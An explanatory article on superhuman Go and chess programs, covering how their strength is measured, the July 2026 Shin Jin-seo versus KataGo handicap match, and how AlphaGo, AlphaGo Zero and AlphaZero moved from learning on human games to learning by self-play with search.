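# Superhuman game programs and the changing role of human data and human players

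## What "superhuman" means in a game, and three thresholds that are often confused

A superhuman game program plays better than the strongest human players. Chess programs reached that level between 1997 and 2006, and Go programs in 2016 and 2017. The early ones relied heavily on human experts, either through rules of thumb that programmers wrote into them or through recorded games they learned from. The strongest programs now generate most of the games they train on, and professional players study with them every day.

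Board games are a convenient place to study what people can still contribute once a machine has surpassed them, because wins are easy to count. Calling a program "superhuman" means only that it beats the best human player. Whether training on human games would still make it stronger, and whether a human partner would still improve its play, are separate questions. People often confuse the three, though the answers can come years apart.

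### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a board game. In chess, two players take turns moving pieces, and whoever traps the enemy king wins. A game can also end in a draw. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins by some number of points.

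Both are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such a game, a move that holds up against the best possible reply also holds up against every other reply, so an engine does not need information about its opponent's habits or anyone's cooperation.

Most engines evaluate positions and search, which means they look ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Many modern engines get their evaluations from neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that training fits to examples. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played. A value network estimates the result of the game from a given position.

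Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 30 percent. Before the engine examines any replies, the value network also rates A higher, with a 52 percent chance of winning against 50 percent for B. The engine then examines the replies. A strong reply to A would cut its chance of winning to 41 percent, while the best reply to B leaves it at 55 percent, so the engine plays B. A real engine repeats this thousands of times per move, looking many moves ahead and searching mostly the moves to which the policy network gives high probabilities.

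Better evaluation can replace a lot of search. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, searched 200 million positions a second. KataGo, a leading Go engine, can evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. The games and the counting methods differ, but the contrast is still large. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that the American computer scientist David Wu developed KataGo as open-source software. KataGo learned mainly through self-play, which means training on games that a program plays against itself or its earlier versions.

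### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength in chess is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, the expected score of A in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is -1 and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If A is 800 points ahead, E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. The formula gives only an average: a score of 0.91 over 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

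The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the standard rule for updating a rating from results: new rating = old rating + K × (actual score - expected score), where K limits how much one game can change the rating. With K at 10, a player facing someone 400 points weaker gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss.

Large rating gaps are hard to handle even among human players. The international chess federation, FIDE, used to count any difference above 400 points as 400. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, noted that this kept every expected score between 8 and 92 percent. Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has applied the full gap to players rated 2650 and above. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* reports that their expected score can now reach 99 percent, or 100 percent once the gap exceeds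 735 points. The formula above still gives 98.6 percent at 735. Expected scores at large gaps are therefore partly a matter of convention, and any comparison of a top engine with a top human involves such a gap.

Testers compile separate rating lists for engines by playing them against each other. If an engine is rated 3,600 on such a list and the human world champion is rated 2,850, the 750-point difference doesn't measure the gap in strength between them, for several reasons.

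The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would leave every prediction the same, so the absolute numbers depend on the chosen starting point. Scales differ even between human pools. By the usual rule of thumb for early computer matches, a United States rating is about 100 points higher than the equivalent FIDE rating.

Games between the two pools could determine the offset between their ratings, but top humans and top engines have hardly played serious even games since 2006. A few more games might not help much. Solving the formula for the rating gap gives 400 × log10(E/(1 - E)), where E is the engine's expected score, and this grows without limit as E approaches 1. If the engine wins every game, the results give only a lower bound on the gap.

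Rating differences within an engine pool also depend on the hardware, thinking time and openings the testers chose. An engine that scores 64 percent against its predecessor has gained about 100 rating points in that pool. But both versions may win every game against a grandmaster, in which case those results would not show the improvement.

### Measuring strength in handicap stones

Go players can also measure a large gap with handicap games. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives a few points in compensation. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before the stronger player's first move. The gap between two players is roughly the number of stones at which each wins half the games. Chess has a cruder equivalent in material odds. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 after Komodo started each game without one of its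 knights.

Handicap games remain informative after even games no longer are, but the gap they measure depends on the time limits. In April 2026 the online event BlueSpot tested professionals against an AI with five minutes each plus three periods of 30 seconds. The forum user xela (2026), in *Code Name*, tallied the games. The human side lost on time in the one game at three stones, won the one game at four, won one of three at five and won both at six. Seven games with changing handicaps prove little, but they suggest that in fast play the gap was well above two stones.

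Estimates for KataGo before July 2026 varied about as widely. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리* reported that KataGo had dominated professionals when giving two stones and had often won when giving three or four. Some analysts thought that even six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul that marked ten years since the engine AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game. By broadcast estimates, he started about 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 percent chance of winning.

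That percentage is an engine's estimate of how the game should go if both sides continue at about the engine's own level, and Shin does not play at that level. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reported that he had put his own chances at around 10 percent.

The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours plus one overtime period of 30 seconds, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. In a game of 290 moves, KataGo therefore had at most about 48 minutes to compute.

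Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo opened with an approach move that the commentator, national team coach Hong Min-pyo, had never seen. Shin still led into the middle game, but a mistake at move 90 made the position close. Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패* attributed the defeat to his failed attempt at move 102 to surround a large white group.

On 19 July he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves. This time he chose a standard 53-move corner sequence, which settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. On 21 July he won the deciding game by 11.5 points after 221 moves and took the match 2–1.

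The margins are more informative than the score. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead in one win and 11.5 ahead in the other, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the first and 7 in the second. Shin may have given up some of those points deliberately, since players in the lead often trade points for safety. Still, the result is consistent with Shin being clearly weaker than the engine and protecting his head start very well.

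Three games are also a tiny sample. A player with a true chance of one in three per game would win at least two out of three about 26 percent of the time. Shin told reporters that he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones, and he did not think his result compared with the single even game that Lee won in 2016. Before the match, he had called it "currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game," International Business Times Australia reported in *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

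A headline that omits the handicap is therefore misleading. Anyone who saw only PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, could reasonably conclude that the best human had caught up with the best engines. The match supports only the narrower claim that the best human, with five hours on his clock and 20 seconds a move for the engine, can compete with a two-stone handicap, which is smaller than many experts expected. People have beaten KataGo in even games, but by steering it into a rare kind of position that it evaluates incorrectly, which doesn't show that they are stronger overall.

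### Three thresholds

Three separate events can hide behind the statement that a program has overtaken people. Each has its own test.

- The match threshold: the engine beats the best humans. The test is a match of even games.
- The data threshold: human games no longer improve the engine's training. The test is to train two versions with the same computing power, one with human games and one without, and to play them against each other.
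- The partner threshold: a human partner no longer improves the engine's play. The test is to play the team against the engine alone, with the same hardware and thinking time.

Passing one threshold does not mean passing the others. An engine can beat every champion and still play some types of position badly, and human games containing those positions could help train it. A person who would lose 99 games out of 100 to the engine might still recognise the one position in which it is about to make a mistake. In principle, an engine could also learn more from its own games than from human games before it is strong enough to beat a champion.

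Even the match threshold is hard to date exactly, and in chess crossing it took about a decade. The last column below shows the result of applying the Elo formula to each score. These figures are only rough indications because there were so few games.

| Year | Human side | Program side | Score, program first | Implied Elo lead of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2–4 | -120 |
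| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue, updated | 3½–2½ | 58 |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 | 0 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 0 |
| 2004 | Three grandmasters | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | 8½–3½ | 154 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 5½–½ | 417 |
| 2005 | Three former FIDE champions | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 8–4 | 120 |
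| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–2 | 120 |

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion. The win was thin evidence of general superiority. The margin was one point over six games. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he had no access to the machine's recent ones, and IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the computer. Conditions favoured the human in 2002, when Kramnik drew a match with Deep Fritz after having a copy to practise against for months.

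The matches of 2005 and 2006 are better evidence, because several programs beat several strong opponents. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz on 21 November 2005 is the last known human victory over a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik, then world champion, lost two games to Deep Fritz and drew four. He lost one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move, so the score slightly overstates the program's strength. But Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors and examined eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, so superiority no longer depended on a purpose-built supercomputer. It is therefore reasonable to date the match threshold in chess to between 1997 and 2006, most likely to the last two years of that range.

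The partner threshold also requires distinguishing augmentation from synergy. A human-engine team, which chess players call a centaur, is a person and an engine playing one side together. Augmentation means that the team plays better than the human alone. Synergy is stricter and means that the team plays better than its best member alone.

Suppose a grandmaster is rated 2,800 and an engine 3,500, with both ratings from the same pool. If they play as a team at 3,400, the engine's help has raised the grandmaster's level by 600 points, which is a large augmentation. But the team would score only about 36 percent against the engine alone, so there is no synergy, and the grandmaster's interventions have brought the team 100 points below the engine's rating. If the team plays at 3,550, it would score about 57 percent against the engine, so there is synergy. The partner threshold concerns only synergy.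 Augmentation is easy to achieve with a strong engine, since a grandmaster who copied its every move would play 700 points above his own level while contributing nothing.

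## Learning from human games, and how a learner can pass its teachers

DeepMind's Go engine, AlphaGo, began its training with imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the moves that human players made in recorded games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

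### Imitating strong players, then playing itself

DeepMind took 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the highest grades there. The games contained 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose. The team set aside a million positions for testing and trained a policy network on the rest for about three weeks, using 50 graphics processors.

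Each training step adjusts the network so that the human's move becomes a little more probable. This stage does not reward winning, so the network also learns to predict strong players' blunders. On the test positions, the most accurate version picked the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from other research groups.

Better prediction generally meant stronger play, but speed mattered too. Without search, the 57.0 percent version won 69 percent of its games against the slightly less accurate network that DeepMind used in matches. When each network was used inside the full program, the 57.0 percent version won only 5 percent of its games, because it needed 55 milliseconds per position instead of the other network's 5 and so could search far less.

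In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the imitation network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. After one day, the network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original imitation network, which by the Elo formula is a lead of at least 240 points. Without search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent against Pachi.

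### Why human games were too few to train the value network

A value network learns from positions paired with the final result. Training it on the same KGS games didn't work.

If White wins a game of 180 moves, the game yields 180 positions, each one stone different from the last and all labelled as wins for White. A large network can lower its training error by memorising the game and its winner, which doesn't help it predict the result of a new game. A set of 29.4 million positions provides 29.4 million separate answers for predicting moves, but only 160,000 for predicting results, or one for every 184 positions.

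Silver and colleagues used the mean squared error to measure the problem. This is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual result, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

| Source of the positions | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play games | 0.226 | 0.234 |

With human games, the error was almost twice as high on new positions as on training positions. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and kept one position from each. To vary the positions, DeepMind had the imitation network play up to a random point in the game, then the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The fall in error on new positions from 0.37 to 0.234 is only a rough measure of improvement, because the new positions in the two rows come from different kinds of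 games. The gap between the errors on training and new positions is better evidence of memorisation, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

Keeping one position from each human game would also have removed the repetition, but it would have left only 160,000 examples. DeepMind would have needed nearly 190 times as many human games to match the self-play set. In this early case, machine games replaced human games because there were too few human games, not because the human moves were too weak.

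The shortage also depended on the training method. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, reported that a single network could avoid this overfitting if it learned to predict moves and results together, with a low weight on the results.

### What the human moves still did inside the search

AlphaGo's search used both the policy network and the value network. At each step, the search added a bonus to each move's average evaluation so far and followed the move with the highest total. The bonus was proportional to the probability that the policy network gave the move. It shrank each time the search tried the move and slowly grew while the search tried others. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo then played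 the move that the search had tried most often.

On DeepMind's internal rating scale, the imitation network scored 1,517 without search, and the full program scored 2,890. Even so, the imitation network supplied better probabilities for the search than the self-play network that beat it in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. In the 2016 engine, self-play games were therefore better for learning to judge positions, while human games were better for learning which moves to examine.

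### Lee Sedol, move 37 and move 78

In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

The best-known move of the match is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play it, and Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying and went on to lose. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this figure comes from the imitation network, so it is a model's estimate of what strong players would do. Estimates for events this rare are hard to check, and nobody has counted how often strong players actually choose such a move.

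A program that started from human moves could play this one because the policy network only influences which moves the search tries first. A move with a low probability gets a small bonus, so the search rarely tries it early on. After a few tries, though, the move's evaluations, which came from self-play and playouts, can outweigh the bonus.

Lee's only win came in the fourth game. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played move 78, which many professionals called a "divine move". AlphaGo's networks had given the move a low probability, which probably kept the search away from it, and the program failed to find the right continuation. In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78.

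### Whether imitation alone can pass its sources

Besides its human examples, AlphaGo had search and the results of its own games. It is less obvious that a program could beat its teachers just by copying their moves.

A model that perfectly copies a mixed group of players can't outperform the best of them. It picks each move exactly as often as the group does, so it earns the group's average score, which is never higher than the best member's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for the case in which all the players face the same positions equally often. They also show that changing how the model picks its moves after training can overcome this limit.

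A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses among moves. At temperature 1, a model that gives three moves probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent plays them at those rates. Lower temperatures make it favor the most probable move, and near 0 it plays the 40 percent move almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models on games from the online server Lichess, capping player ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models' only input was the written list of moves, with no board or rules. Each model then played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three reduced levels. The ratings are on Lichess's scale, which uses Glicko-2, a relative of Elo.

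At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives a figure closer to 1450 for the 1000 model. That model was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, so it played about 450 to 500 points above the best of them. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

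### The majority vote and its limits

Always playing the most probable move amounts to holding a vote among the players in the data. Suppose three players each find the right move 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any one of them. With eleven such players, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time.

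In chess, the right move can be the most common one without having a majority, because players can make different mistakes. For example, two players might each find the right move in a position 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the first player always makes one bad move and the second always makes a different one. In the combined data, the right move has 40 percent and each bad move has 30, so a model that always plays the most common move gets this position right every time.

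The gain depends on the players making different mistakes. If the three players in the first example learned from the same flawed book and all go wrong in the same 40 percent of positions, they always vote alike, and the majority is right 60 percent of the time, as often as each player alone. If their mistakes coincide in this way in half of all positions and are independent in the other half, the majority is right 62.4 percent of the time.

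Voting can also make things worse. If 70 percent of players fall into a certain trap, a model at temperature 1 avoids it 30 percent of the time, while a model at a temperature near 0 never does. Low temperature helps overall only if positions where the most common move is good outweigh positions like this one.

They apparently did for players rated below 1000. Using Stockfish's estimates, Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move compared with temperature 1, with much of the gain in a small share of positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but sometimes blunder in different ways.

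It is less clear why the third model failed. The paper's explanation is that players rated up to 1500 vary less in their choices, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Variety fell as the cap rose, but the team could measure it only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and some endgames. Another possibility is that a network of this size, working from a list of moves, could not play much above 1500. All three models would then stop at roughly the same level whatever their data. Training a larger network with the same cap of 1500 would help to separate the two explanations.

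Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained an imitation model with about four times as many adjustable numbers on 1.07 billion Lichess games and had it always play its top move. It reached a rating of 1837, but on a scale calibrated to Stockfish, which can't be compared directly with Lichess ratings. The training games also had a minimum rating of 1800 and no maximum, so the result can't show whether the model passed its best sources. Badanin describes the model as far weaker than programs that search.

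There is also a limit to what a vote can find. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that voting removes errors, but gives no evidence that it finds solutions a human expert could not devise. If only one strong player in 10,000 would choose a move, as with Move 37, a model that always plays the most common human move will never play it, however good it is.

### Learning from players who share mistakes

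Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what can still help a learner when a vote does not in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts still answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. This setup favours voting because random errors scatter over many wrong answers, while correct answers all match. Chess players probably make the same mistakes as each other more often than these simulated experts did.

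Even if the non-experts share a misconception, a model can still do well when people write mostly about what they know, because correct answers then outnumber the misconception in the training data. With enough experts who kept closely to their own subjects, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. The chess equivalent would be players who steer towards the endgames they understand best, so that the recorded games contain more good examples than bad ones of each type of endgame.

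Combining knowledge was harder. On questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both, the model was correct 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60 percent.

Voting has the same limit when all the votes come from one model. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three language models on 150 competition-mathematics questions, taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each question. When the vote was wrong, often none of the 16 answers was correct, so no other way of counting them could have helped. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Computing the answer with a program corrected more errors than it introduced, because the calculation did not depend on which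 answer the model favored. Board games allow a similar check, since an engine can play a line to the end and determine the winner from the rules.

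## Self-play with search: how a program makes data better than its own play

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 used search only in matches. In its self-play training games, its networks chose moves without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, also searched before every move of its training games. Search usually finds better moves than the network proposes, so the network could learn from better moves than it could have played alone.

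According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind trained the value network of the version that beat Lee Sedol on fast games played by the full program, including its search, and repeated the process several times. AlphaGo Zero also learned to choose moves from games played with search, and it no longer used human games.

### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that does the work of both a policy network and a value network. Training starts with random numbers in the network, so its first proposals are worthless. The program then repeats four steps:

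1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game.
2. A search of 1,600 visits, lasting about 0.4 seconds, examines the moves. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities.
3. The program picks a move using the new probabilities and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the actual result. The adjusted network then guides the search in later games.

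Each visit starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the search includes the evaluation in the average value of every move along the line. AlphaGo Zero dropped the 2016 program's fast playouts to the end of the game.

At each position along the line, the search adds a bonus to each move's average evaluation, as the 2016 program did, and follows the move with the highest total:

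Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average evaluation that the move has received so far, from -1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It starts at 0.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move, which is also known as its prior.
- N is the number of visits to all the moves in this position together.
- n is the number of visits to this move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

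### A position worked by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, and c is 1. Both totals are zero before the first visit, so we start the search with A, which has the higher prior. The evaluations in the last column are invented.

| Visit | Total for A | Total for B | Move tried | Evaluation returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
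| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A | -0.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.55 | B | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.53 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | B | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.49 | B | +0.3 |

A looks fine at first. On the second visit, the search looks one move further and finds a strong reply, which cuts A's average to -0.2. On the third visit, A's total is -0.2 + 0.7 × √2 / 3 = 0.13, while B's is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42, so the search switches to B. A's total rises with each visit to B, and if B's evaluations continued in the same way, A would be visited again on the tenth visit.

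After eight visits, A has two and B has six. The training target is therefore 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, whereas the network started with 0.7 and 0.3. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it would play B three times out of four. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

### What training minimises

Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, the loss, over many stored positions:

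loss = (z - v)² - Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result for the player to move, +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. π is the search's probability for a move, and p is the network's. The sum runs over all legal moves. The last term is regularisation, a small penalty that discourages the network from memorising its examples. In that term, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

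In the example, the middle term starts at -(0.25 × log 0.7 + 0.75 × log 0.3), or about 0.99 with natural logarithms. It reaches its minimum of about 0.56 when the network's probabilities equal the search's. If the network estimated the result at 0.1 and the player to move then won, the first term would add (1 - 0.1)² = 0.81, and training would raise the estimate.

Training on one position changes the network only slightly. But the network uses the same weights for every position, so this training also changes the priors it gives to moves in similar positions. The next time such a position comes up, B might start with a prior of 0.4 or 0.5, and the search would waste fewer visits on A.

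### Why the loop can climb past its own data

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the same method independently of DeepMind and called it Expert Iteration (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). The slow search is the expert, and the fast network is the apprentice that imitates it. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells.

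Their experiments tested the two halves of the loop separately. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, which ran 10,000 simulated games per move and used no network. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so imitation made it about as strong as the search. Then they used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network made each search take twice as long, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

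The guided search can then supply training data for the next round. In each round, the network's potential improvement depends on how much better the search plays than the network does, and its actual improvement also depends on how well it learns to copy the search. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's search was still far ahead of its network. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

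The network also plays better if it learns the whole distribution of visits rather than only the chosen move. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on each kind of target. The two predicted the teacher's move about equally well, but the one trained on the distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the distribution gives them similar probabilities, so the network is penalized only slightly for confusing them. Training can then concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

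Search relies on the evaluations of the network it is used to train, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. Suppose the network rates a position at +0.8 because it misjudges a doomed group of stones as safe, and the search misses the error too. If the opponent then captures the group and wins, the result is -1 and the squared error is 3.24, so training lowers the estimate sharply. Such corrections are easiest near the end of the game, where few moves separate a position from its result. Searches from earlier positions then reach these corrected evaluations and improve as well.

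The rules are enough to compute a game's result, so no expert has to supply it. The result is still an imperfect label, because the current program played both sides and the winner may differ from who would have won with perfect play.

### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Learning from self-play is much older than deep networks. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in papers up to 1967, introduced what later researchers called temporal-difference learning. This method moves the evaluation of a position towards the evaluation of a later position in the game. If a position looks even but the program is clearly winning two moves later, it raises its evaluation of the earlier position without waiting for the final result.

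Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning with a neural network and reached master level at backgammon by playing against itself. It still relied on handcrafted descriptions of the position. The dice in backgammon also lead to varied positions whatever moves the program makes, while chess and Go have no such source of variety.

Self-play had worked less well in Go, where two earlier programs that learned this way, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. Like TD-Gammon, they learned to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero also learned which moves to search, and it trained a much larger network on far more games.

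### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the time limits of that match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

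The 100–0 score reflects better engineering as well as the switch to self-play. DeepMind trained four kinds of network on the same set of self-play games and played them against each other. Switching from the older program's type of network to a residual one, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

DeepMind made a more informative comparison by holding the network design constant. It trained a second network on the KGS games, the human games that the first AlphaGo had used, and tested both networks on professional games.

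| Test | Network trained on human games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted moves better and played better at the start of training, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours. According to the article's main text, the human-trained network also predicted winners better, but the article's table of errors shows the opposite.

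Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded in a commentary that programs that learn from the results of their own actions (reinforcement learning) can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. The comparison supports this for Go, but it doesn't settle whether human games can still improve training. The self-play network learned from about 30 times as many games, and each of its moves used 1,600 visits of search, so this was not the equal comparison that the data threshold requires.

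The closest DeepMind came to such a test was a match against AlphaGo Master, the version that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the older program's handcrafted inputs and playouts. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep as in the three-day run, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself and beat Master 89–11. The result suggests that human games gave Master no lasting advantage. But we can't conclude that they did any harm, because the two programs differed in more than their starting data.

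By October 2017, human games were clearly unnecessary for superhuman Go. They probably no longer improved the final strength of a program with DeepMind's resources, though nobody had run a clean test of this. Training on human games still gave a program a head start, but in the three-day run self-play caught up in less than a day.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

A method tuned for Go might have failed at chess or shogi (Japanese chess). Go has simple moves and a uniform board, while chess has pieces that move in different ways, special rules and many draws. Shogi players can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied one version of the loop, AlphaZero, to all three games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random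 play, with nearly identical settings.

They then played 100 games in each, with one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

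AlphaZero's chess score of 64 out of 100, with no losses, corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish under the match conditions. The exact size of the lead is somewhat uncertain because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and there is no agreed way to equate such different hardware. The fixed minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions.

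Before AlphaZero, the chess program Meep had already reached master level through self-play from random settings. According to Silver and colleagues, it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, but it relied on handcrafted features of the position. AlphaZero did not use such features, and in training it found each of the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

AlphaZero shows that a program can do without human games and human strategy, but DeepMind's engineers still designed the learning system. They programmed the rules, which the search needs to work out the position after each move and which decide the result. They arranged the network's inputs as a grid to match the board. For AlphaGo Zero, they also turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting it, since this does not change a Go position's value. AlphaZero dropped this shortcut because chess and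 shogi lack the symmetry. The engineers also chose the network design, the learning rates and a maximum game length. They tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically and reused them for AlphaZero, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves in each game.

### Noisy results and forgetting

The loop is not guaranteed to improve the program every time. Plaat notes that experiments and engineering drove many of the best-known advances in this field, and that much of the theory is still missing.

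Noise in game results is a problem because a late blunder can reverse the outcome. The search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, which reduces the effect of their errors. Traditional chess engines instead select the best reply at each step and pass a single evaluation back to the current position, so one large error can decide the move.

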